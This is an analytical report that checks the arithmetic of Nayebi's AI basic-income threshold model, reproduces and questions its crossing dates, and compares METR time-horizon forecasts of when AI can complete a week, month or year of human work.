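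The starting figure for capture may be too high. It comes from *Corporate Income Tax* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The report puts the average effective rate for profitable large corporations at 16% in 2014 but only 9% in 2018, after a 2017 law cut the top rate from 35% to 21%. At 9% capture, the threshold is 7.7. But a federal corporate rate excludes state taxes and shareholders' taxes on dividends, so the public's total take from capital is larger than either figure.

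The threshold rises proportionally as the automated share falls. Nayebi's 42% is the share that employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected to be automated by 2027. In the same survey, the share at the time was 34%, which would raise the threshold to 6.9.

Elasticity has a limited effect on the threshold because, in the rearranged formula, it only shifts weight between S (1.90) and Aκ̄ (3.54). A higher elasticity puts more weight on S, the smaller number, and so lowers the threshold. If the required share were above 3.54, for instance because the government captured very little, a higher elasticity would raise the threshold.

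A country that invests more has a higher threshold, even though it has more capital to tax. This is again because of the low elasticity. Abundant capital makes automated tasks cheap, so the economy spends less on them and capital's share of income falls. Faster depreciation lowers the threshold, and Nayebi notes that AI assets may wear out faster than other capital.

Nayebi also calculates how competition among AI firms changes the threshold. He models m equal firms under Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the resulting price is above cost. The markup, as a fraction of the price, is 1/(m × ε), where ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. Nayebi sets ε at 1 and adds the markup to capital's share as pure profit, so the budget requires a capital-income share of S − 1/m instead of S. With the 2025 inputs, the threshold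 is 3.4 for a monopoly, 4.6 for two firms, 5.2 for five and 5.4 for ten, compared with 5.6 under perfect competition. He presents this as a result about funding, not a case for monopoly, which brings dependence and exclusion.

The size of the effect is doubtful. A markup is a fraction of the AI firms' own sales, but the formula treats it as a fraction of GDP. For a monopolist, the markup is 1/(1 × 1) = 100%, so profit would equal all of GDP. If AI firms' sales were a tenth of GDP, their profit could be at most a tenth of GDP, and even a monopoly would lower the threshold only from 5.6 to 5.4.

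### Capital cannot earn more than everything

The working above gives a required capital-income share, S, of 1.90, but a share of total income cannot exceed 1.

With capture at 14.5% and costs at 60%, the government nets 0.145 × 0.40 = 5.8% of AI income. Even if every dollar earned in the United States went to the owners of AI, the government would net only 5.8% of GDP. This would pay for a transfer of a little over $6,000 a year per adult, about half of the one the model is supposed to fund.

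The required share S does not depend on the automated share, the elasticity or γ, so neither greater capability nor wider automation can lower it. Nayebi calls the fixed automated share conservative because automating more tasks would lower the threshold. The threshold in the formula does fall in that case, but S stays at 1.90.

The formula still returns a finite threshold because it holds the capital-output ratio at 3.28 while γ rises, which lets R grow without limit. In the production function itself, the shares of capital and labor always add up to 1, so R cannot exceed 1. R reaches 1 at γ = 2.38 × 1.54 = 3.7, and above that level no quantity of capital and labor gives a capital-output ratio of 3.28. The equations therefore have no solution at the threshold of 5.6, though they do have one at the threshold of 3.2 for one-third capture, which is just below 3.7.

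These are the required shares for other combinations of capture and costs, with the transfer still at 11% of GDP. A share above 1 is impossible.

| Public capture | No costs | Costs 20% | Costs 50% | Costs 60% | Costs 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.22 | 1.53 | 2.44 | 3.06 | 4.89 |
| 14.5% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 3.03 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

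If costs are 60%, capture must be at least 27.5% for any level of AI capability to fund the transfer. If capture is 14.5%, costs must be below about 24%. Capture of 33% with costs at 60% nets 13.2% of AI income, which is enough for some level of capability to fund the transfer, but the same capture is not enough if costs rise to 75%.

The 60% cost figure greatly raises the required share, but it is based on the gross margin of one company, OpenAI. Much of what an AI company spends goes on computing, which is income to the owners of chips and data centers, who also pay tax. A good part of the 60% is therefore capital income that the government can tax elsewhere in the economy. Leaving costs out entirely lowers the required share at 14.5% capture to 0.76, which is possible, though still very high.

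Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports an official estimate that labor received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The labor share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series fell another 0.7% in the third quarter. Owners of capital, counted broadly, therefore receive about 47%. Even in the case that passes the test, with capture at 33% and costs at 60%, their share would have to rise to 83%, leaving 17% for workers.

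With γ at 1, the inputs to Nayebi's model imply a capital-income share of only 14%, not that 47%. To match today's division of income, γ would already have to be about 2.2. This is little evidence that AI has doubled the productivity of automation, since capital also earned far more than 14% in 2000, when labor's share was 63.9%. Part of the problem is that A comes from an index set to 1 in 2017. A different base year would change A, the 14% and the threshold without changing anything in the economy. Doubling A this way would raise the threshold by 27%.

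Economic growth could ease the limit, because a transfer that stayed at $12,000 while output rose would become a smaller fraction of GDP. With capital's share at today's 47% and the government netting 5.8% of it, GDP would have to be about four times its present size to fund the transfer. That would take well over a century at 1.1% growth a year, so growth helps only if AI speeds it up a great deal. Nayebi's calculation excludes this possibility by fixing the transfer at 11% of output.

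### A capability gain that lowers output

The second difficulty is that, in the production function, better AI lowers output if the economy keeps the same machines and workers. Raising γ enlarges the first term in the bracket, and a larger bracket means lower output.

With Nayebi's inputs, where capital starts out earning 14% of income, doubling γ cuts output by 36%. The automated term grows by a factor of 2^1.515 = 2.86, so the bracket rises from 0.14 + 0.86 = 1 to 0.40 + 0.86 = 1.26. Raising 1.26 to the power 1/ρ, which is −1.94, gives 0.64. If γ rises all the way to 5.6, output falls by 86%. Capital's share of income then reaches 69%, but output is so much smaller that capital and the government both earn less in total than they did at the start.

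Nayebi uses γ to scale the weight of the automated tasks because he wanted capability to keep a strong influence. The usual way to represent better machines is to multiply the capital, so that one machine does the work of two. In this model, the automated term would then contain γ^ρ, which shrinks towards zero as γ grows because ρ is negative. He describes his approach as letting the automated tasks replicate faster, much as if capital were doing a larger fraction of all tasks.

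It is true that γ^ρ shrinks, but that is how the usual version makes output rise: the bracket gets smaller and the negative exponent turns this into a gain. The two versions compare as follows when γ doubles and the amounts of capital and labor stay the same:

| What γ multiplies | Output | Capital-income share |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of automated tasks (Nayebi) | Falls 36% | Rises from 14% to 32% |
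| The capital itself (usual version) | Rises 9% | Falls from 14% to 10% |

The result therefore depends on this choice. With the usual version, no capability threshold exists, because each improvement lowers the share of income from which the government draws its revenue. With capital kept at 3.28 times output, unlimited capability would raise output by only about a third, and capital's share would approach zero.

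The parent model, by Aghion and colleagues, helps explain what went wrong. When the automated share of tasks rises in that model, capital is spread over more tasks, so each gets less, an effect they call capital-depleting. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those gets more labor. Output rises on balance only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor. Nayebi's γ enlarges the automated block in the same way but leaves the human block at 58% of the original tasks, so capital is spread more thinly while labor does not become more concentrated. At the threshold, the automated block counts as 5.6 × 0.42, or about 235% of the original tasks.

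A version in which the human share shrank as the automated share grew would avoid this, but capability would then have a ceiling, because machines would be doing everything at γ = 2.4.

### What the technical appendix adds

The technical appendix in the current version of the paper contains proofs and an extension but resolves neither difficulty. The proof of the threshold solves the budget equation for γ without requiring R to be at most 1. The extension lets households choose how much to save instead of fixing the saving rate. One step there relies on the fact that an extra unit of capital cannot add more to output than the average unit produces. This is equivalent to capital's share being at most 1, but Nayebi uses it only to compare saving rates and does not apply it to the threshold.

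The main text comes closer to the second difficulty. It allows γ to keep growing if capital grows in proportion to γ^(1/(1−σ)), so that output still rises at its normal rate. With σ at 0.66, the exponent is 2.94, and each doubling of capability requires 7.7 times as much capital to keep output from falling. Reaching a γ of 5.6 would take nearly 160 times today's capital. An economy that invests 22% of its output could not build that much, and the capital-output ratio would pass 500 instead of staying at 3.28. On this path the automated term in the bracket never changes, so capital's share stays at 14% however capable AI becomes, and the transfer is never funded.

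Both checks are arithmetic on the model's own equations, not published criticism by other economists. The budget condition, Θ(1 − c) × R ≥ b, is sound accounting and gives a useful minimum for public capture whatever one believes about AI. The link from γ to R is weak, and the thresholds of 5.6 and 3.2 both depend on it. The 3.2 threshold passes the first check but fails the second.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests the opposite about that link. It treats AI software and physical capital as separate inputs. As long as people remain essential for some tasks, AI's share of income may rise for a time but then tends to zero, because the scarce human work becomes expensive. Physical capital keeps a share between 0 and 1. Capital's share approaches 1 only when AI can do every essential task, and the income then goes to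 the owners of computing hardware and robots, not to the owners of the software. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a tax on AI services to raise little in the long run, and they favor a basic income paid from taxes on capital in general. In their account, the revenue for a large transfer depends mainly on whether any essential work remains that only people can do. Assuming a fixed automated share of 42% leaves this question out.

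## Crossing dates under fast, semi-fast, moderate and slow growth

Nayebi calculated his four dates for funding a basic income from one threshold and four assumptions about how quickly AI's productivity doubles. The dates are easy to reproduce and depend much more on the assumed growth rate than on taxes or costs. In 2026 he published a revised version of the paper without the dates.

### Where the four rates come from

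The parameter γ is the productivity of AI on tasks that machines already do. Nayebi sets it at 1 in 2025 and lets it double every year (fast), every 2 years (semi-fast), every 5 years (moderate) or every 10 years (slow).

He supports this range with trends in other quantities. The slow rate is close to the 9.1-year doubling time he derives from language models' prediction errors, and the semi-fast rate is close to the 2.3-year doubling time for chip performance. The moderate rate lies between those two. Task length and training compute both doubled in about seven months or less, so productivity grows more slowly than either even in the fast scenario.

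Even the slow scenario assumes growth of 7% a year. With a 20-year doubling time, or 3.5% a year, the crossing would come in about 2081, so the slow scenario's date of 2052 is not the latest possible. The fact that three of the four dates fall before 2040 is little evidence that the crossing will come that early, because Nayebi chose the rates and attached no probabilities to them.

### Reproducing the dates

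With Nayebi's figures for the United States, the threshold in 2025 is 5.6, or about 2.48 doublings above the starting level of 1. It rises by almost 0.4% a year, which is 0.0054 of a doubling. In the slow scenario γ gains 0.1 of a doubling a year, so the gap closes by 0.0946 of a doubling a year, and the wait is 2.48/0.0946 = 26.2 years. The same calculation for all four scenarios, counting from the start of 2025, gives:

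| Scenario | Doubling time | Calculated crossing | First whole year above the threshold | γ at that point | Threshold at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 year | 2027.5 | 2028 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Semi-fast | 2 years | 2030.0 | 2031 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Moderate | 5 years | 2037.8 | 2038 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Slow | 10 years | 2051.2 | 2052 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The fourth column matches all four published dates, so the dates are consistent with a calculation that checks for a crossing once a year. Checking yearly matters most in the semi-fast scenario. At the start of 2030, γ is 5.66, half a percent below the threshold of 5.69, so the date becomes 2031. If running costs were 59% of AI income instead of 60%, the date would be 2030.

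The gradual rise in the threshold also delays two of the published dates. With the threshold fixed at 5.6, the semi-fast date would be 2030 instead of 2031, and the slow date would be 2050 instead of 2052.

### How far policy and costs move the dates

The published dates span 24 years. By comparison, changing one other input at a time has these effects:

| Change | Doublings | Fast | Semi-fast | Moderate | Slow |
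|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public capture 33% instead of 14.5% | −0.78 | 9 months earlier | 1.6 years earlier | 4.0 years earlier | 8.3 years earlier |
| Running costs 75% instead of 50% | +0.66 | 8 months later | 1.3 years later | 3.4 years later | 7.0 years later |
| Starting level 2 instead of 1 | −1.00 | 1 year earlier | 2.0 years earlier | 5.1 years earlier | 10.6 years earlier |
| Automated share 34% instead of 42% | +0.30 | 4 months later | 7 months later | 1.6 years later | 3.2 years later |

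Raising public capture to one third never brings the crossing forward as much as moving to the next faster scenario. For example, it brings the slow crossing forward to 2043, but the moderate scenario crosses in late 2037 without reform.

This comparison depends partly on the ranges chosen, because Nayebi varies the doubling time tenfold but public capture by a factor of only 2.3. In every scenario, raising public capture to a third moves the date about as much as shortening the doubling time by 30%. That is a large effect for a tax policy, and governments control tax policy much more directly than the pace of AI progress.

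The effect of a reform also depends on when it starts. If one-third capture took effect in 2030, it would be too late to change the fast or semi-fast dates, but it would still move the slow date forward by eight years. A government that expects fast growth would have to act earlier, and would gain only a few months.

The formula treats capture and growth as independent, but Nayebi acknowledges that a tax on AI profits might deter useful investment or drive firms abroad. He does not claim to have found the best tax rate. In the model, moving to one-third capture would no longer bring the crossing date forward if it lengthened the doubling time by about 45%, for instance from 2 years to 2.9.

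In the revised paper, Nayebi uses other countries' tax rates as rough stand-ins for public capture and keeps the other inputs at their US values. The threshold is 7.7 at the United Arab Emirates' 9% rate, 5.0 at Singapore's 17%, 4.4 at Sweden's 20.6%, 4.2 at Norway's 22% and 3.5 at Japan's 29.7%. He gives no crossing dates for these thresholds. Under his original growth rates, the Emirates would cross about 12 years after Japan in the slow scenario and 14 months after in the fast one. The real difference may be smaller, because Abu Dhabi also has large state investment funds, which a tax rate leaves out.

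### Nobody has measured γ

Nayebi defines γ = 1 as the productivity of automation before AI and also uses 1 as its value in 2025. This assumes that AI had not made automated tasks any more productive by then, although businesses were already using it. If γ was already above 1 in 2025, all four dates are too late.

The growth rate is harder to defend because it is based on trends in quantities other than γ. Even task length, which Nayebi considers closer to γ than ordinary test scores are, is an imperfect substitute, because a system can become capable of much longer tasks while improving only slightly at the tasks it already does.

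*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism by which this could happen. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the system fails each step with probability ε, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time:

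| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Success on a 10-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90.4% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 95.1% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 97.5% |

Two doublings of task length raise success on the 10-step task by only 8%, and further doublings cannot raise it above 100%. Real tasks differ from this model because systems can notice and correct their mistakes, but the example still shows why γ may grow more slowly than task length. Once a system does a task reliably, its accuracy can improve only a little, so the system has to become faster or cheaper for γ to keep doubling on that task.

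When AI can complete longer tasks, it can take over work that people do now. In Nayebi's model, that would raise the automated share, but he holds this share fixed at 42%. The scenarios therefore leave out the most direct economic benefit of a longer time horizon.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI progress in research, treats time horizon and efficiency separately. It uses METR's 4.3-month doubling time for the time horizon but assumes that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks doubles only every 9 months. The range for the efficiency doubling time is wide, from about 4 to 20 months.

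An experiment on professional work suggests a much slower pace. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models. Each additional year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. People could therefore do 8.7% more tasks per hour with each year's models, a rate that would double their hourly output in a little over 8 years.

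Having any AI made a far bigger difference than having a newer model. Across the 13 models, people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without it, because they finished sooner. If automated tasks had a similar one-time gain before 2025, γ would start nearer 2 than 1, even if it grew slowly afterwards.

Merali measured people working with AI, though, while γ describes work that machines do on their own. The people may have held the newer models back, since the models' unaided work improved with more training compute but the quality of the assisted work stayed about the same across model generations. Participants also used a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what current AI agents can do.

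Suppose γ was 1 in 2025. If it doubled every 9 months, like fixed-task efficiency, it would cross the threshold in late 2026. If it grew at the pace of Merali's professionals, it would cross in 2046. This 20-year gap is nearly as wide as the one between Nayebi's fast and slow scenarios, so this evidence does little to narrow his range.

### Illustrative paths and a conservative baseline

One of Nayebi's two replies to such objections is that the growth paths are illustrative. This is a fair defense of using round numbers without proving that any of them is right. But it also means that the dates are only as well supported as the growth rates, so a reader who wants to cite 2031 as the year when a basic income becomes affordable would first need to argue for a two-year doubling time.

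His other reply is that the baseline is conservative, because wider automation would lower the threshold and bring the dates forward. This effect is larger for later crossings. If the automated share rose by one percentage point a year from 42%, the fast crossing would come only a month earlier, because the share would have little time to rise before mid-2027. The slow crossing would come six years earlier, in 2045. Holding the share fixed is a reasonable simplification for two or three years, but it is hard to believe for 26 years, especially when AI's productivity is supposed to rise sixfold over that period.

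The crossing dates could be too early even though the assumptions about automation are conservative. Public capture may be lower than 14.5%, and γ may grow more slowly than in any of the four scenarios.

### The 2026 version drops the dates

The dates appeared in the 2025 version of the paper. The AI, Ethics, and Society conference accepted a revised version for 2026 under the title *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, and this version has no growth scenarios or crossing dates. Nayebi writes that he deliberately does not predict when AI will cross the threshold.

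Instead of the growth curves, he shows how uncertain the capability threshold is. At current US capture, the threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 as running costs vary from 50% to 75%. At one-third capture, it ranges from 2.4 to 4.4 when he includes uncertainty about both costs and the elasticity of substitution. He argues that these levels are not obviously out of reach, so governments should settle early how to share the gains.

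Removing the dates answers the objection that the growth rates lack evidence, but the previous section's objections to the threshold still apply.

He also proposes that statistical agencies and independent evaluators regularly estimate γ and the automated share, with uncertainty intervals and separate figures for each industry. Tax authorities would publish how much AI income the public captures. Such estimates could soon rule out some of his original scenarios. By the end of 2026, γ would be 4 in the fast scenario, 2 in the semi-fast, 1.3 in the moderate and 1.15 in the slow. A measurement off by 30% would be enough to distinguish the fast scenario from the slow one, but not the moderate from the slow.

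### If the threshold is wrong

The basic income would not be affordable on any of the four dates, even if γ grows exactly as assumed, because funding it would require capital to earn 190% of national income, which is impossible.

In Nayebi's formula, higher capture only makes the crossing happen sooner. But with the limit on capital's share, a government that captures less than 27.5% can never fund the transfer at these running costs, however much AI improves. Of the five countries' tax rates above, only Japan's is high enough.

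Nayebi comes close to this conclusion in the revised paper. He warns that countries near the US level of capture cannot rely on capability growth alone for results within a politically relevant time. His formula implies, though, that growth alone would eventually be enough.

One-third capture passes this check, and the formula then gives crossing dates of 2027 under fast growth, 2029 under semi-fast, 2034 under moderate and 2043 under slow. These dates are no more reliable, because the production function still wrongly implies that better AI can lower output.

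The scenarios remain useful for judging how much an error in the threshold matters. If a better model gave a threshold of 50 instead of 5.6, the additional 3.2 or so doublings would delay the crossing by a little over three years in the fast scenario and by 33 years in the slow one.

The scenarios can also help in choosing policies when the growth rate is unknown. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine four illustrative scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and public budgets, and argue that policies that work well across scenarios would be especially valuable. Higher public capture is a good candidate, since the government collects more from any given amount of AI income whether γ doubles every year or every ten years. That advantage would disappear if the tax shrank AI income enough to offset the higher rate. Nayebi's scenarios cannot be used to test this because they fix the growth rate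 in advance.

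## Dating when AI can do a week, a month or a year of work

Nayebi's dates depend on a kind of productivity that nobody has measured. Projections based on task length avoid this problem, because both the time horizon and the threshold are measured in hours of human work. A working day is 8 hours, a week 40, a month 167 and a year 2,000. A system with a one-day horizon needs 2.3 doublings to reach a week, another 2.1 to reach a month and another 3.6 to reach a year, or about eight in all.

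### Why a month

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as their main threshold for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people at tasks they have a month to do would also beat people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, after about a month, many new hires are finishing their onboarding and beginning to create value. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to learn how an organization works and then do jobs that depend on that knowledge.

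Neither reason makes 167 hours a natural boundary. Ngo's argument is about outperforming experts at tasks of every kind, while the time horizon requires only a 50% chance of success on software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out this difference. Onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. A threshold of four months would be about as easy to defend and would delay the crossing by two doubling times.

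A month-long task on METR's scale may also take much less than a month for someone who knows the code, because METR times people who are new to it. At the ratios METR found on its own software, someone who knew the code could finish a 167-hour task in 9 to 33 hours, or one to four working days. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, since a contractor who spends a month on a codebase gets to know it.

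METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Much of an ordinary month at work consists of short tasks, so AI could take over a good deal of it before reaching a one-month horizon. But success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

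### METR's 2025 estimate of mid-2029

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029. As a rough check, we can start from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. One month is 6.5 doublings away, which takes 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling and gives the end of 2028. Their estimate is about half a year later because their trend line passes below o3.

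The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. The researchers made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error, including resampling the tasks, runs and models. They also tried ten combinations of settings for weighting similar tasks and fitting the curves, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much human completion times vary. The interval stayed fairly narrow because few of the resulting lines had a doubling time much longer than eight months.

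Using only models from 2024 and 2025 had a much larger effect, putting about half the probability in 2027 or late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this version because it rested on only seven models, but it has been more accurate so far than their main forecast. A line matching the main forecast, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days, passes through 2.6 hours in February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

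The gap has since widened. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the latest models in METR's November update, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when the horizon on the 2025 line was 5.5 hours. That line reaches one week in the spring of 2028, so the models reached it more than a year and a half early. METR changed its tasks twice in between, which may account for part of the difference.

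### Crossing dates from a day to a year

Malo, Yu and Qiu ask whether organizations will soon build software that they now buy (*The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026). To estimate when AI might be capable enough, they fitted one line to METR's frontier models since 2019 and another to those since 2023, for which the doubling time was 129 days. They fitted both lines for time horizons at 50% success and again at 80%. In the table, the dates that name a month are theirs, and the less precise ones follow from the slopes of their lines.

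| Threshold | 50% success, trend since 2023 | 50% success, trend since 2019 | 80% success, trend since 2023 | 80% success, trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 hours | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Week, 40 hours | December 2026 | November 2027 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Month, 167 hours | September 2027 | November 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Year, 2,000 hours | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | August 2032 |

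Malo and colleagues resampled the models 10,000 times and refitted the lines each time. On the recent trend, 90% of the dates for reaching a month of work at 50% success fell between April 2027 and February 2028. This range understates the uncertainty because resampling the models does not account for errors that shift all their horizons together. If all the horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the date would move by about five months.

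They also left out models with horizons above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers estimates unreliable. The rule is sensible, but it removes only high values, which makes recent growth look slower. It excluded a model from April 2026 with an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, when the recent trend line was at about 10 hours.

To test the method on past data, Malo and colleagues fitted a line to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight models released after the first coding agents appeared in February 2025. All eight were above the line, with a median horizon 3.6 times the predicted one. That is 1.85 doublings, so a forecast with a seven-month doubling time would have dated those horizons about 13 months too late. Once growth speeds up, nearly every later model will be above the old line, so the eight results are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that growth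 sped up, but not that it will keep speeding up.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it reached the one-week threshold three months earlier than projected from the trend since 2023 and 14 months earlier than projected from the longer trend. So the more recent trend seems the better guide for the next threshold or two.

### Other forecasts and what happened

Some forecasts were too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and doing much larger training runs, which might have produced an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short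 of that. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months after GPT-5. On the newer tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, a rise of 1.75 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. The 8-hour horizon came about half a year later than in the optimistic case, through fast growth over several models rather than in one leap. Anyone who expected a slowdown because the leap didn't come was also wrong.

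A reader replying to tdo (2025) in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* drew a different conclusion from GPT-5. The reader thought its 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose growth curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. The reader was probably right that this date was too early, since even the April 2026 model with the 17.4-hour horizon had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours. But 4 hours was then less than half a doubling away, so the curve was off by months rather than years.

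Forecasters have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she no longer found this plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. METR's November update, which reported a one-week horizon, supports her correction.

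*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

### How the starting level moves the date

If we start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a month of work (167 hours) is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away. At a doubling time of 7 months, that takes about 27 months, which puts the crossing in the spring of 2028. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 16 months, or June 2027, and 3.6 months gives about 14 months, or the spring of 2027.

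But METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower one, or 3.7 doublings, almost as far as the distance from 12 hours to a month. The wait for a one-month horizon, in months from February 2026, depends on both inputs:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 35 | 22 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 27 | 16 | 14 |
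| 66 hours | 9 | 6 | 5 |

With the horizon fixed at 12 hours, the wait differs by 13 months between the slowest and fastest growth rates. With the doubling time fixed at 4.3 months, it differs by 16 months between the lowest and highest starting horizons. A better estimate of the horizon would therefore improve a forecast based on this one measurement at least as much as a better estimate of the growth rate would.

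Later measurements have made the bottom row unlikely. All three of its dates had passed by late November 2026, when the latest models in METR's update had horizons of about a week, not a month.

If we start instead from GPT-6 Astra, with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, a month of work is only 2.1 doublings away. That takes about 14 months at the slow rate, 9 at the 4.3-month rate and 7 at the fast rate, which gives late 2027, June 2027 and spring 2027. The 4.3-month rate gives the same date from either model because horizons grew at about that rate between them. The slow and fast dates are now 7 months apart instead of 13 because fewer doublings remain. "About a week" is an imprecise starting level, but a true horizon of 30 or 50 hours would move the date at the fastest rate by no more than a month and a half.

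A year of work is still 5.6 doublings from 40 hours, so its date depends much more on the doubling time. AI would reach it in early 2030 with a doubling time of 7 months, in September 2028 with 4.3 months and in May 2028 with 3.6 months.

### 50% or 80% success

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays every crossing by the same number of doublings, as long as the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant. The ratio has been nearly constant so far, at 5.5 for GPT-5 and 5.6 for the April 2026 model. A ratio of 5.6 is 2.5 doublings, which take about 11 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months and 17 months at a doubling time of 7 months. In the projections by Malo and colleagues, the delay for a one-month horizon is 12 months on the recent trend and 21 months on the longer one.

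The appropriate success rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a program can check the work, a company can run the system several times and keep a successful result. But many failures are on tasks the system fails every time, and extra attempts don't help with those. GPT-5, for example, always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success on the third where its results were mixed, one attempt would succeed on 50% of all the tasks, two attempts on 58%, and any number of attempts on no more than 67%, which is still short of 80%.

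For work in which mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, even an 80% success rate is too low. If a system's 80% horizon is 5.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon on METR's fitted curve is about 300 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For the April 2026 model, the 99% horizon would be between three and four minutes. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a one-month horizon at 99% success would come about three years after a one-month horizon at 50%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the curve holds at success rates so far from 50%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

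### Horizons longer than the longest tasks

METR can measure a 12-hour horizon because it has tasks both shorter and longer than 12 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and the longest in the January set took about 30 hours. These tasks are too short to measure a one-month horizon directly, so METR would have to infer it from the shape of the fitted curve.

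On a curve as steep as the April 2026 model's, a system with a one-month horizon would complete 92% of 8-hour tasks, and a system with a one-year horizon would complete 99%. If all 31 of the longest tasks in METR's January set took exactly 8 hours, the one-month system would fail two or three and the one-year system one at most. Faulty scoring on a couple of tasks could make the two systems look the same, although their horizons are 3.6 doublings apart.

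The longer tasks in METR's November update bring the one-month threshold closer to what METR can test. The remaining difficulty is measuring how long people take to do such long tasks. If half the human attempts failed, as in Kwa and colleagues' data, timing three successful attempts at a one-month task would require six attempts and up to 1,000 hours of skilled work. The same procedure would take up to 12,000 hours for a one-year task. By comparison, all the human timings in their 2025 paper took a total of 2,529 hours.

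METR estimates the length of most long tasks, so its date for when AI can do a month of work would depend largely on these estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, METR would announce that AI had reached one month one doubling time too early.

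## Whether benchmark progress carries over to paid work

A one-month time horizon on a benchmark matters to an employer only if AI can also do a month of the employer's own work. That work is usually harder for AI than a benchmark task of the same length, because instructions are vague, colleagues hold much of the context, and no program can check the result. If AI's horizon on real work stays a fixed fraction of its benchmark horizon, every crossing date is later by the same amount. If the fraction keeps shrinking, the horizon on real work takes longer to double, and the most distant dates move the most.

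### A constant gap and a widening gap

If the benchmark horizon is always k times as long as the horizon on real work, the real-work horizon reaches any threshold T × log₂ k later than the benchmark horizon does, where T is the doubling time. A tenfold gap is a delay of 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

A worked example starts with a benchmark horizon of 40 hours, doubling every 4.3 months, and a real-work horizon of 4 hours. The real-work horizon also doubles every 4.3 months in the constant case, but every 8.6 months in the widening case.

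| Threshold | Wait on the benchmark | Wait on real work, constant gap | Wait on real work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week, 40 hours | None | 14 months | 29 months |
| Month, 167 hours | 9 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| Year, 2,000 hours | 24 months | 39 months | 77 months |

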